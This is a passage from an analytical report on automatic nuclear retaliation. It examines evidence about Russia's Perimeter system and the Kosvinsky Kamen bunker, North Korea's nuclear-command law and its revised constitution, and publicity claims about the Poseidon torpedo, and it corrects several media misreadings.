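| Steel | About 20,000 tonnes | From 2018 | The Insider |
| Electric cable | More than 600 km | 2018–2024 | Danwatch |
| Electric cable, peak year | 361.4 km | 2020 | The Insider |
| Light fittings | 5,429 | 2020 | The Insider |
| Transformers | 30 | 2020 | The Insider |
| Ventilation units | 160 | 2020 | The Insider |
| Fuel | About 3 million litres | Last eight years | Rodina |
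| Underground chambers | At least 24 | | The Insider |
| Distance between main and emergency exits | About 2.5 km | | The Insider |

Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. Professor Per Goltermann of the Technical University of Denmark estimated that the concrete would have been enough for at least 150,000 square metres of surface. He calculated this from the quantity of concrete, and nobody has measured the floor space.

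The figures leave little doubt that Russia built something very large under the mountain. They don't show when the work ended, because the reporters stopped copying documents in 2024, and a list of cables and fans can't show what the control equipment does. BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026), a report by a Russian business news site, noted that The Times admitted it could not confirm the exact purpose of parts of the complex. In the same report, the academician Arbatov dismissed most of what the foreign press writes about the system as supposition.

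The military's purchases also included air filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, earthquake-resistant air conditioning and more than five thousand lights, all of which a staff would need to live and work underground during a war. Russia evidently did not build a sealed vault that could run without people. The purchases are still compatible with an automatic mode, because a crew would have to look after the machines even then.

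### What Khalin and Andreyev wrote

The claim that Perimeter has an automatic mode comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired Russian major general who helped develop the system. Khodorkovsky writes that Khalin came back in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. Khalin described the results in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper.

In 2022, Khalin wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty, a trial stage before full service. Russian officers commonly use "automation" for any equipment that helps commanders handle data and orders. Such equipment is just as necessary when a person decides, so the word alone is weak evidence that Perimeter can act without a human decision.

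In 2025, a colonel named Y. Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. His account does not fully match Khalin's. If the automation system had not yet reached experimental duty in 2022, the years of trials must have been an earlier stage or involved other equipment. But both men describe new equipment being tested, and their dates are consistent with a project whose biggest purchases came in 2020 and 2021.

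Khalin went further in 2026, writing that the facility had the technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig quotes the Russian phrase in which Khalin wrote that the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode". Russian officers distinguish between these two adjectives, and Khalin used them as alternatives, so a translation error cannot explain the claim.

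In Khodorkovsky's paraphrase, Khalin wrote that Russia's military and political leaders now had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in either mode. The leaders would choose which mode to use. Khalin did not write that they had chosen the automatic mode, or under what circumstances they would.

Khalin's statement appeared in a veterans' newspaper, where former missile officers write about their service, mostly for one another. The paper does not speak for the government. Khalin had direct knowledge of the controls, but he was also praising his own work and may have described it as more finished or more reliable than it is. A deliberate bluff seems less likely from him than from Korobushin, who was talking to Americans, because Khalin was addressing old colleagues who would have been harder to fool. However, anyone could read the paper, and a retired general who reveals real secrets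 risks prison, so either he judged the statement harmless or somebody in authority was content for it to appear.

He is probably the best published source on what the equipment can do, but a weaker one on how Russia would use it. The president and the General Staff decide the orders that govern an activation, and a designer may not have seen them.

### Whether Russia revived anything

Danwatch wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant, and its headline said that Russia had "reactivated" the system. InternetUA's *Deep Under the Urals They Hide the "Dead Hand"* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Sunday Times article that made the same claim, describes Putin as reviving a Cold War programme from inside the mountain. A few days later, Christensen (2026) gave an even simpler version in *Afsløring af dommedagsplan*, telling readers of the Danish tabloid B.T.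 that Russia had revived a top-secret nuclear system, under a headline calling Putin paranoid.

Podvig rejected this reading within days. "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. On his blog he accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade, but he saw no sign that it had changed the principles of the command system. He also disputed the talk of paranoia, arguing that any state that relies on nuclear retaliation needs a command system that can survive an attack.

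Podvig's best evidence was a photograph that the Dossier Center's own investigators had found. It shows a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates Object 1335. According to the poster, engineers proposed a command post with "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. In 1981 they measured the mountain's rock and found it unusually transparent to radio waves. Construction began in 1982 under the codename Grot and "continues to the present day", authorised first by Soviet decisions and then by decrees of Russian presidents. Podvig concluded from the full chronology that the post had been operating for some time and had never closed.

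Podvig disclosed that the Dossier Center quoted him in its article, so he is not a detached critic of the investigation. He considered that article the most detailed of the three and noted that it avoided the "reactivation" framing. Khodorkovsky also described a complex that Russia had built over decades, so two of the people closest to the Russian version of the story did not present it as a revival.

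The best evidence on the other side is Andreyev's date, because a facility that went on combat duty in 2023 may have been off duty before. But new control equipment also has to pass trials and enter service when it replaces older equipment in the same place, and the poster makes that the more natural explanation. Analysts probably hadn't all written off the mountain, either. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, from 2020, discussed Kosvinsky Kamen as a well-known Russian bunker because of its connection with Perimeter. Lewis had included it even earlier in *The Mineshaft Gap*, a report on the bunkers where Putin and Trump planned to fight a nuclear war.

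Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear proliferation, is the most prominent expert to see a major change. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Yesina, 2026) quotes him as saying that the control system for Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is inside the mountain and that Perimeter is apparently being modernised on a large scale. He thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. The system could already have been active before this work. Lewis and Podvig agree that the work was large, and they differ mainly over whether it shows a new fear on Russia's part.

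The purchases don't settle that. Russia may well have worried about American weapons in 2018, but the Soviet Union had already wanted a post of this kind in the 1970s, and Russia kept building. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, connected the protection of the site with the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. That attack may have confirmed to Russian planners that they had been right to dig deep, but it cannot be why they started, because the United States dropped the bombs in June 2025, after nearly all the purchases in the documents and two years after Andreyev's date for combat duty.

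The importance of this one mountain complex is also debatable. The War Zone reported that parts of it may lie under about 1,000 feet of granite, but cautioned that no facility is certain to survive modern nuclear weapons. Podvig counts Object 1335 as one of many reserve command posts, some of them in aircraft. If he is right, destroying it would not be enough to prevent Russian forces from retaliating, and a fault in its automatic mode would not be the only risk.

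### Whether the automatic mode is new

The experts' disagreement about the controls is harder to resolve. Khodorkovsky says the modernisation made it possible to retaliate without a final decision by an officer in the bunker. Podvig replies that the Soviet system could already do this.

Podvig's case against the revival is stronger than his case that an automatic mode already existed, because Belyakov's 1985 complaint is evidence against such a mode. A procedure that could in principle run without an officer is also different from equipment built and tested to do so. If Khalin's account is accurate, he and his colleagues installed such equipment. They may have replaced an old automatic mode with a modern one, but Podvig gives too little weight to the possibility that they added something earlier generals had refused.

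His argument is stronger when he separates what a system can do from how its owners use it. Khalin's sentence shows at most that the equipment offers a choice of modes, and Russia may leave the automatic mode unused, as Podvig believes the Soviet Union did.

Even on the most alarming reading, the system isn't always on. In Khodorkovsky's account, the leaders first activate the automatic mode. The modern post is therefore very different from Kahn's machine, but nobody has published the rules on how early in a crisis the leaders may switch the system on.

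Other changes to Perimeter are less disputed. Because the rock lets radio waves through, the post can transmit from antennas deep inside the mountain, which are harder to destroy than masts on the surface. According to InternetUA's summary of a Sunday Times report, Object 1335 sends long-wave signals to the command rockets' mobile launchers. The first command missile was based in a silo. Later ones, Gorn and Sirena, used the mobile Pioneer and Topol missiles, and Khodorkovsky reports that Russia planned to take delivery of Sirena-M, based on the newer Yars, by 2025. According to Podvig, later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments.

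These changes make it more likely that an order gets through after an attack, but they have no bearing on who gives it.

### What officials have said since 2011

Russian officials have confirmed much less about Perimeter than the Russian press has printed. Sergei Karakayev, then commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, discussed the system with the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011. *Strike of Retribution* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, presents the interview as the first official acknowledgement of the system and quotes him: "Yes, the Perimeter system exists today. It is on combat duty." He linked it to the need for a retaliatory strike. These remarks confirm that Russia kept the system in service, which counts against the claim that it had to be revived in 2018, but they don't establish whether a person or a machine would order the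 strike.

Putin came closer to discussing Object 1335 in November 2020, when he said that a new command bunker for the nuclear forces was almost complete. He did not say where it was. The timing fits Kosvinsky Kamen, where contractors were then installing hundreds of kilometres of cable and thousands of lights, work that usually comes late in construction, but he may have meant another bunker. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin also told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". Citing other reports, the newspaper added that a Cold War system called Perimeter would launch missiles automatically. Readers could easily have thought that Putin had been talking about automatic launch.

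Former president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand in a threat to the United States in 2025 but did not explain how it worked. The statements by Karakayev and Putin remain the most useful official ones, and neither man claimed in them that Russian missiles would fire without a human decision.

### How a Russian claim came home from the West

State media were less careful in the autumn of 2026. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, published Yesina's article the day after the investigation appeared. She credited British and Danish journalists with finding that Russia had modernised its system of "automatic" retaliation. She did not mention Khalin, the Russian general whose words were the best evidence for an automatic mode.

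She then claimed far more than Khalin had. She wrote that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command rockets after processing data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and that it can act without an order from the defence ministry. She named no source for this. She also described a timer mode much like the one that Soviet planners reportedly dropped. The article ends with a quotation from one of the developers, "Vladimir Yarynin". The name is apparently a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, who had spent years explaining that people made the final decision.

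Other outlets added details. Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, opened *Doomsday Automation* (2026) with the report in The Times. Life.ru claimed in the headline that the system had a neural network, and described a machine that "strikes without an order". Lenta.ru's *Russians Comment on the Modernisation of the Soviet Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (2026) took its details of the bunker from the nationalist outlet Tsargrad, which was retelling the Western investigation. Lenta.ru linked to Rossiyskaya Gazeta when it called Perimeter automatic. By this stage, reports had added that after a surge of gamma radiation the system would wait 20 minutes for a command and then launch everything that was left.

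The parliamentary newspaper's article two weeks later describes a similar waiting period, but there a quiet interval shuts the system down, whereas in the earlier account silence fires the missiles. In the newspaper's version, which it attributes to Yarynich, the system checks for signs of nuclear explosions and then for a working line to the General Staff. If the line is open and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts itself off on the assumption that the leaders are alive. If the line is dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who makes the final decision.

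Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, took this description by a Russian colonel from a 2009 article in the American magazine Wired, but gave the magazine's name as "Weird" and the year as 2006. For the rest, it relied largely on The Sunday Times and Blair's 1993 article, which were also foreign accounts of what Russians had said.

Khalin's claim spread in the same way but changed more as it was repeated. He had written that the equipment could work in either of two modes. The investigators cited this, along with the scale of the building work, as reasons to think that the Dead Hand had been revived. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, then reported an automatic system as an established fact, citing foreign journalists. A reader abroad could easily take its article for official confirmation of what the Western press had suspected, although the article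 adds only errors to Khalin's original sentence.

None of this looks like a planned campaign. Rodina, which shares a publisher and chief editor with Rossiyskaya Gazeta, called Perimeter "automated" one day after that paper had called it "automatic". The state broadcaster's news site, Vesti, contradicted itself within seven hours. Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, quoted a political philosopher who insisted that nobody had ever switched the system off and described it as a means of passing on an order, much as Podvig does. That evening, Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of the Russian "Perimeter" System*, opened by reporting that Perimeter would set the nuclear forces in motion if contact with the leadership failed. Mikhail Khodarenok, the retired colonel she was quoting, had also specified that the enemy must already have carried out nuclear strikes on Russia.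 Her opening sentence omitted this condition, which made it seem that a loss of communications alone could start a nuclear war.

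## North Korea's promise of an automatic nuclear strike

The claim about Perimeter's automatic mode comes from one retired general, but North Korea put a similar claim into law. On 8 September 2022 its parliament adopted a law under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. In May 2026, newspapers wrongly reported that the country's constitution now orders such a strike if a foreign power kills its leader, Kim Jong Un. The words in the headlines come from the 2022 law, and that clause does not mention Kim's death. There is no public evidence of a machine that would launch North Korean missiles, and the state's publicised drills show people carrying out orders from above.

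### Article 3, clause by clause

NK News' *North Korea's new nuclear law drives nail in the coffin of denuclearization* called the law the most detailed official account of the country's nuclear command so far. Nearly all of that detail is in Article 3, which has three clauses.

Under the first, the nuclear forces obey the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, Kim Jong Un, who has "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. An earlier law, from 2013, gave the final say to the Supreme Commander of the army, a post Kim also holds. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, writing in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, thinks the change of title moved the decision from the military to the national level, where political factors also count. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, an American website about North Korea, suggests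 that the change may reflect strains between the leadership and the army. If so, Kim would be less likely to let officers decide.

The second clause creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. Lee expects it to include senior party and state officials and military commanders, with a secretariat that sends codes to the launch units. This is informed guesswork, because North Korea has not published a list of members.

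Under the famous third clause, if the command system is "placed in danger" by a hostile attack, a nuclear strike follows automatically, according to an "operation plan decided in advance". A fuller quotation printed by We Are The Mighty, an American website on military affairs, includes "the starting point of provocation and the command" among the targets.

The condition for a strike is much looser than the Soviet one. A Soviet reserve post needed advance permission, nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders before it could send a launch order. The North Korean clause requires only an attack that endangers the command system, and the attack need not be nuclear or successful. Taken literally, the clause means that one air raid on a communications bunker would start a nuclear war, even if Kim were alive and in contact with his forces.

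That would also contradict the first clause, since the strike would go ahead without Kim, who holds all the decisive powers. The easiest way to reconcile the two clauses is to suppose that Kim has already made the decision by approving the plan. The automatic-strike clause would then describe a standing order, and anyone who carried it out would be obeying him.

The Korean wording doesn't settle who or what would launch the strike. Russian officers use separate adjectives for automated and automatic modes, but the Korean clause has a single adverb, *jadongjeogeuro*. Korean speakers use it both for machines and for things that happen as a matter of course, such as the renewal of a contract. The verb, *danhaeng*, means to carry out a decisive step, and Korean newspapers often use it for a cabinet reshuffle. It is a slightly odd verb for a machine's action, but it doesn't rule out a machine.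 The verb is also passive, and the sentence doesn't name anyone who would launch the strike.

The law also allows Kim to strike first if he judges that an attack on the leadership or the command system is imminent. The automatic strike is a fallback in case he waits too long.

### What the constitution says about Kim and his weapons

North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. The South Korean government released a text in May, and the North Korean web portal Naenara posted the official version on 10 November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The constitution had been offline since March 2024. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the official text is consistent with the one Seoul had obtained.

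The relevant article is Article 89, which replaced Article 103 of the old constitution. *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, sets translations of the two side by side.

| Text | Who commands the nuclear forces | Role for anyone else | Automatic strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 law, Article 3 | Kim, with "all decisive powers" | A command organisation assists him | Yes, if an attack endangers the command system |
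| 2023 constitution, Article 103 | Kim, as commander of all the armed forces; no separate mention of nuclear forces | None | No |
| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, with explicit authority over the nuclear forces | Kim may delegate their use to the state nuclear command organisation | No |

Article 89 therefore gives authority over nuclear weapons to people. Kim commands the weapons and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to a body of officials. The article does not require him to delegate, and it sets no condition for doing so, such as an attack or his own death. In one passage of its commentary, ISW wrote that he "should" delegate, which would make it a duty, but its own translation of the article uses "may". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also uses "may", and the Russian news agency Sputnik, which consulted the text on Naenara, reported that he can delegate.

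The headlines were very different. In *North Korean constitution now requires nuclear missile strike*, a New York Post story based on a report in The Telegraph, Crane (2026) wrote that the strike would follow if a foreign power killed Kim. But the sentence she quoted as proof came from "the revised Article 3 of North Korea's nuclear-policy law", not the constitution. It matches the 2022 English text almost word for word, with only small changes such as "if" in place of "in case". Parliament may have amended the law in March as well, but nothing in the quotation is new.

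Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* shows how the mistake could arise. Its headline places the mechanism in the constitution, but the text describes Article 89 correctly and then moves on to the nuclear policy law. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* also places the threat in the constitution, then quotes the law as reported by another news outlet. South Korean intelligence had briefed parliament on the amendments soon after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the timing made a four-year-old clause look like a response to his killing.

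IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* is more cautious in its text than in its headline, saying that the revision "appears to elevate" the principles of the 2022 law to the constitution. The revision did elevate Kim's sole command, but the automatic strike remained only in the ordinary law.

It is harder to tell whether Article 89 changed anything in practice. ISW calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command and reads it as a move towards a more decentralised system. 38 North's *Quick Take* says the article very probably just publicises existing war plans, and that the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. The second claim is doubtful, because under that law the command organisation only assists Kim, and 38 North's own study of it four years earlier found nothing to suggest that he meant to pass launch authority to a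 successor. The published permission to delegate is new, even though the war plans may well predate it.

A commentary in War on the Rocks accepts that Article 89 may codify existing practice but argues that its place in the constitution still matters because it removes deniability. That may make it harder for Kim to back away from the threat in public, but it has no bearing on what an officer would do if communications were cut.

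### What a launching machine would need

If the clause describes a machine, the machine has to detect an attack on the command system. Sensors like those in the Soviet trigger design would be of little use to Kim, because the attack he has most reason to fear is conventional, and a conventional bomb on a bunker produces no radiation. South Korea's Kill Chain plan provides for precision strikes on North Korean missile launchers and decision-makers, and a companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the leadership and the main military sites. To detect such an attack, a machine would have to rely largely on a loss of communications, which a power cut can also cause.

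North Korea can't easily fill the gap by detecting incoming missiles because, as Lee points out, its early-warning system is weak.

North Korea's missiles also make an automatic strike difficult. Soviet silos could fire without their crews, but North Korea has put much effort into mobile launchers, which crews have to drive out of hiding and prepare. The crews may also have to fit the warheads. 38 North's 2022 study suggests that a leader determined to keep sole control might store warheads and missiles in separate places under separate commanders, and bring them together only in a crisis. A computer in Pyongyang could send such units an order, but people would still have to carry it out.

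Lee nevertheless thinks the clause most resembles Perimeter, and expects North Korea to try to build something like it in the long term. He describes Perimeter as firing by itself when the leadership comes under attack, citing an article on an American military website that calls it a "doomsday device". The Perimeter that the Soviet Union actually put into service relied on officers in a bunker, so a North Korean copy of it probably would too. Lee's phrase "in the long term" suggests that he did not believe North Korea had such a system in 2022.

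If North Korea had built an automatic launch system, outsiders could easily have missed it. Cheon (2019) concluded in *DPRK's NC3 System* that it was clear who had the final say over the country's nuclear weapons and which forces operated the missiles, but many other questions about the command system remained open. Later North Korean laws answer some of those questions, but not the ones about sensors and radio links.

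### Officers who could fire without Kim

Some analysts interpret the automatic clause to mean that someone other than Kim Jong Un would give the order. Seo Dong-gu, in a Korean study of North Korea's new nuclear posture, reads it as conditional delegation. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned that a catastrophic miscalculation would become more likely if Kim handed launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis. In *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, Ellen Kim wrote of a commitment to automation "at lower levels of authority" and worried about its effects in a crisis.

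Lee called delegation an excessive interpretation of the clause. The text supported him in 2022, but Article 89 has weakened his objection, since the constitution now names both the power to delegate and the body that would receive it. Article 89 also makes an automated system less likely, because a leader who had automated retaliation would have less need to authorise a committee to carry it out.

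38 North's 2022 study distinguishes several arrangements that are often all called "delegation". Kim could name a line of successors who would take over his political authority. He could order a strike himself and let the military choose the details. He could give officers conditional authority to fire if they lost contact with him, which is pre-delegation in the strict sense, or he could limit that authority to units with short-range weapons and keep control of the long-range missiles himself. In the study's view, the law largely follows a fifth model, which it calls "automatic", although no machine decides anything. Kim prepares what is in effect a standing order to strike fixed targets, and passes it to his commanders when he fears that an attack is about to remove him.

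This fits the "operation plan decided in advance" better than the others do, and it means Kim does not have to trust anyone's judgement. But the study regards deterrence on this model as highly fragile, and one weakness is timing. In a surprise attack, he may die before he passes on the order, and the arrangement would then fail just when he needs it. If he passes it on early, his commanders will have an order already in force during the most confused days of a crisis.

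Pre-delegation would allow for retaliation after a surprise attack, but it requires officers whom Kim trusts with nuclear weapons and who would actually fire them. He has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did. *North Korea's Party–Military Relations* (2017), a Korean journal article, argued that he was using nuclear weapons partly to keep the professional military weak, through a vertical chain of command centred on himself. If so, he would be reluctant to give generals the authority to use those weapons.

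Kim can more easily trust the members of the command organisation, because he picks them. But if they are in the same bunker as him, one strike could kill them all, so they would need a separate command centre and a working communications link to the launchers. ISW notes that mobile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the centre altogether. The survivors would also have to be willing to fire. 38 North's study raises the possibility that a successor would hold back to save himself, which is plausible because launching after Kim's death would be close to suicide.

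If Kim never used the permission to delegate, all these problems would remain, and ISW concedes that his willingness to delegate in practice is unclear. Its *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026) repeats that North Korea is adopting a more "delegative" structure. That conclusion still rests mainly on the wording of the constitution and on the spread of missiles to more kinds of launcher. The spread of missiles gives Kim a reason to delegate but doesn't prove that he has.

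### A threat in law only

The last possibility is that the clause has no procedure behind it, in which case North Korea could have published it without having the sensors, communication links or loyal officers to carry it out. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* treats the clause mainly as a signal, meant to deter a decapitation strike by showing that such a strike would not disable the country's nuclear forces. That purpose would fit the clause's vague wording. An operating rule would have to specify what counts as danger, but a threat works better if South Korean planners have to guess.

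Few analysts call the clause empty, with good reason. If Kim had made no arrangement to carry it out, killing him might neutralise his arsenal, and he would know it. Sealed orders for a few missile units would be easy to issue and nearly impossible for outsiders to detect. He seems more likely to have arranged something of the kind than nothing, though the arrangement may be much less reliable than the law implies.

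Seo judged North Korea's threat to use nuclear weapons first against the South to be "more than a bluff", citing the North's short-range nuclear capability and aggressive strategic culture. This only indirectly supports the threat of an automatic strike, because Kim would order a first strike himself while in full control of his forces, and an automatic strike has to work when he has lost that control.

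North Korea could intend its promise as a signal and still have a plan to carry it out. In *Quick Take*, 38 North reads Article 89 both as a message to audiences at home and abroad and as a rough description of what North Korea would do.

### Haekbangashoe and the counterattack drills

North Korea has revealed much more about its nuclear command system than its law explains. In March 2023 state media reported that Kim had been briefed on Haekbangashoe, or "nuclear trigger". The Jakarta Post's *North Korea's Kim orders more production of weapons-grade nuclear materials* (2023) describes it as a computerised system for managing all the country's nuclear weapons. According to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, it connects the "nuclear button" in Kim's office with tactical nuclear units on the eastern, central and western fronts.

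The units had rehearsed just before that briefing, on 18 and 19 March. North Korea Leadership Watch's *KJU Attends and Guides Tactical Nuclear Weapons Counterattack Simulation* reproduces the state media report. On the first day, the troops repeatedly practised issuing and receiving a nuclear attack order, handling the weapons and switching quickly to an attack posture. On the second, they checked the procedures for authenticating the final order and the system for approving a launch, then fired a ballistic missile with a dummy warhead from the north-west of the country. It exploded 800 metres above its target in the sea, 800 kilometres away.

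A second exercise, on 22 April 2024, was the first that state media called a demonstration of Haekbangashoe. In the official account, reported by Asia Business Daily, units operated the counterattack command system after the "Volcano Alert", the highest state of nuclear alarm, and launch crews then fired large rockets with mock nuclear warheads. Kim watched from an observation post. *North Korea's Kim Jong Un oversees nuclear counterattack missile test*, published by Space War, reports that in May 2025 the military inspected the system again before another counterattack drill.

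These are all steps in a system of central human control. An order comes down from the top, people check that it is genuine, somebody approves the launch and a crew fires. An automatic system would also need authentication, because the launchers would still have to recognise a valid signal, but a separate launch approval is hard to reconcile with a strike that nobody has to approve. The published accounts do not describe any unit firing because it has lost contact with Kim.

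A link from Kim's desk to the short-range units also counts against the mixed arrangement in which those units would be the first to receive their own launch authority. Kim would have the most reason to delegate control of these weapons in a fast-moving war, yet state media make a point of portraying him as the one who controls them.

The drills are weaker evidence of how well any of this works. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, finds that they demonstrate "advanced proficiency" in command and control and in authenticating orders, but the descriptions of those procedures come from North Korean state media. Outsiders can track the rockets, though accounts of their flights also differ. Michigan Public's *North Korean leader Kim led rocket drills that simulated a nuclear counterattack* (2024) reports that state media gave a range of 352 kilometres for the April launch, while the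 South Korean military measured about 300. The South Korean military's spokesman thought the North was probably exaggerating the rockets' accuracy, doubted that it had perfected warheads small enough for them, and suggested that the exercise might have been a test of weapons for export to Russia.

Specialists don't fully agree on what Haekbangashoe does, either. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup* describes it as a system for switching rocket launchers from conventional to nuclear ammunition, a much narrower job than managing the whole arsenal.

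The drills also do not rule out a hidden plan for Kim's death, because a dictator has little to gain from being filmed while his generals practise governing without him. State media reported in March 2023 that troops had rehearsed the attack order under "various simulated emergency circumstances", but did not list them. One of these may have been the loss of the leader. If so, the units would have been practising what the automatic clause requires, with people carrying out every step.

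## What the publicity about the Poseidon torpedo claims

Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. According to official claims, it can find its own way across an ocean to an enemy coast once a submarine has launched it. Nothing in those claims suggests that it would launch without an order, whereas North Korea's parliament and General Khalin both used the word "automatic" about a nuclear strike. Even so, newspapers in Russia and abroad call Poseidon a "doomsday weapon", which makes it sound like Kahn's machine.

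### What Poseidon is supposed to do

Most figures in circulation come from military commentators and the press. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) cautioned that few confirmed details were public. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026), in the Norwegian newspaper The Barents Observer, gives the weapon's size and range only as claims. The Russian newspaper Izvestia published slightly different figures in an October 2026 article, which the Chinese news site ifeng translated.

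| Property | Usual claim | Differing figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 m (Nilsen) | About 20 m (Izvestia) |
| Range | 10,000 km (Nilsen) | Almost unlimited (Izvestia) |
| Speed | 60–70 knots, or 110–130 km/h (Izvestia) | 100 knots, or 185 km/h (experts cited by Lenta.ru) |
| Maximum depth | 1,000 m (Nilsen) | |
| Warhead | More powerful than the Sarmat missile (Putin) | |

Poseidon would be very slow for a strategic weapon. Lenta.ru cites a calculation by Army Recognition, a defence news site, that it could cover 10,000 kilometres in 90 hours. A ballistic missile covers a similar distance in less than half an hour. The calculation only divides the claimed range by a speed of about 60 knots, so it does not independently confirm either figure. Army Recognition concluded that the torpedo suits targets such as naval bases and coastal industry, which will still be in the same place one to four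 days later.

Putin claimed in 2018 that Poseidon was several times faster than submarines, surface ships and the most modern torpedoes. The usual figures don't support the claim about torpedoes. Alexei Leonkov, a Russian military commentator who admires the weapon, gave 90 kilometres per hour as the speed of the fastest torpedo he could think of. At 130 kilometres per hour, Poseidon would be about 44% faster.

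Putin also called it quiet, but a vehicle moving at that speed underwater makes a lot of noise. Dmitry Boltenkov, another Russian commentator, thought an enemy could find Poseidon only by chance, but according to Lenta.ru he was describing a torpedo moving slowly at its working depth. A Poseidon moving slowly enough to be quiet would probably need much longer than 90 hours.

The warhead's power is even less certain. In October 2025, Putin called Poseidon significantly more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's new heavy intercontinental missile, according to *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers’ heroism*, a summary of his remarks by the Russian state news agency TASS. Sarmat carries several warheads, and the summary does not specify whether he meant one of them or the full load. Western analysts think Russia probably exaggerates the torpedo's abilities in general, according to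 the Slovak news report *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk* (Noviny.sk, 2026).

### From a slide on television to a submarine at sea

The idea of a giant thermonuclear torpedo is much older than the publicity about Poseidon. According to Izvestia, Soviet designers considered one in the 1950s as another way to deliver a heavy warhead. Two design bureaus began preliminary work on Poseidon around 1990, and prototypes went to sea in the mid-2000s.

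The public first saw the Poseidon torpedo in November 2015, when the Russian channel NTV broadcast a slide about a previously unannounced project called Status-6. According to the slide, the weapon was meant to destroy important economic targets on an enemy's coast and cause assured, unacceptable damage by leaving wide areas too contaminated for military, economic or other use for a long time. The slide gave no information about who or what would launch the weapon.

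Western governments later reported, citing intelligence, that Russia was testing a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, which they called Kanyon and connected with Status-6. The leak may have been deliberate, but Russia did not invent the project for the broadcast. According to Nilsen, work on Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry the torpedo, began in July 2014, more than a year before the broadcast.

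Putin made the first official announcement of Poseidon on 1 March 2018, in his annual address to parliament. In RFE/RL's transcript, *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, he described the vehicle as if it already existed. He said it could travel between continents at "extreme depths", carry a conventional or nuclear warhead, and attack aircraft carrier groups as well as coasts. He also said its reactor was a hundred times smaller than a submarine's, and that years of tests on it had ended in December 2017. But he then said these tests had allowed Russia "to begin developing" the strategic weapon.

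The audience saw video clips, which ICDS's *Putin's Speech* (2018), a commentary from an Estonian research institute, called "fantasy military cartoons". Putin presented weapons at very different stages of development together, including an air-launched missile that was already in trial service. In *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, Cooper had to sort the six systems by how likely they were to enter service.

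Putin made the next major claim on 29 October 2025, when he told wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the vehicle with its booster motor and the reactor had then powered it "for a certain period of time". TASS's summary of his remarks gives no distance, depth or duration. If his account is true, Putin had described the vehicle's performance in the present tense more than seven years before Russia first ran the reactor after a submarine launch.

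A working reactor would not make Poseidon a usable weapon either. Three days earlier, Putin had praised a test of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, but the Arms Control Association notes that he said the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile.

Outsiders can follow the submarine more easily than the torpedo. Russia launched Khabarovsk on 1 November 2025, although it had planned to have the vessel in service by 2020. The submarine first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Officials made no announcement this time, but Russian military blogs and the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow think tank cited by the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews, reported the voyage. Nilsen reports that Khabarovsk can carry six Poseidons, that work on a second submarine began in 2025 and that Russia is building a base for the weapon on the Pacific. This is good evidence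 that Russia is spending heavily on Poseidon, but it does not establish that the torpedo works.

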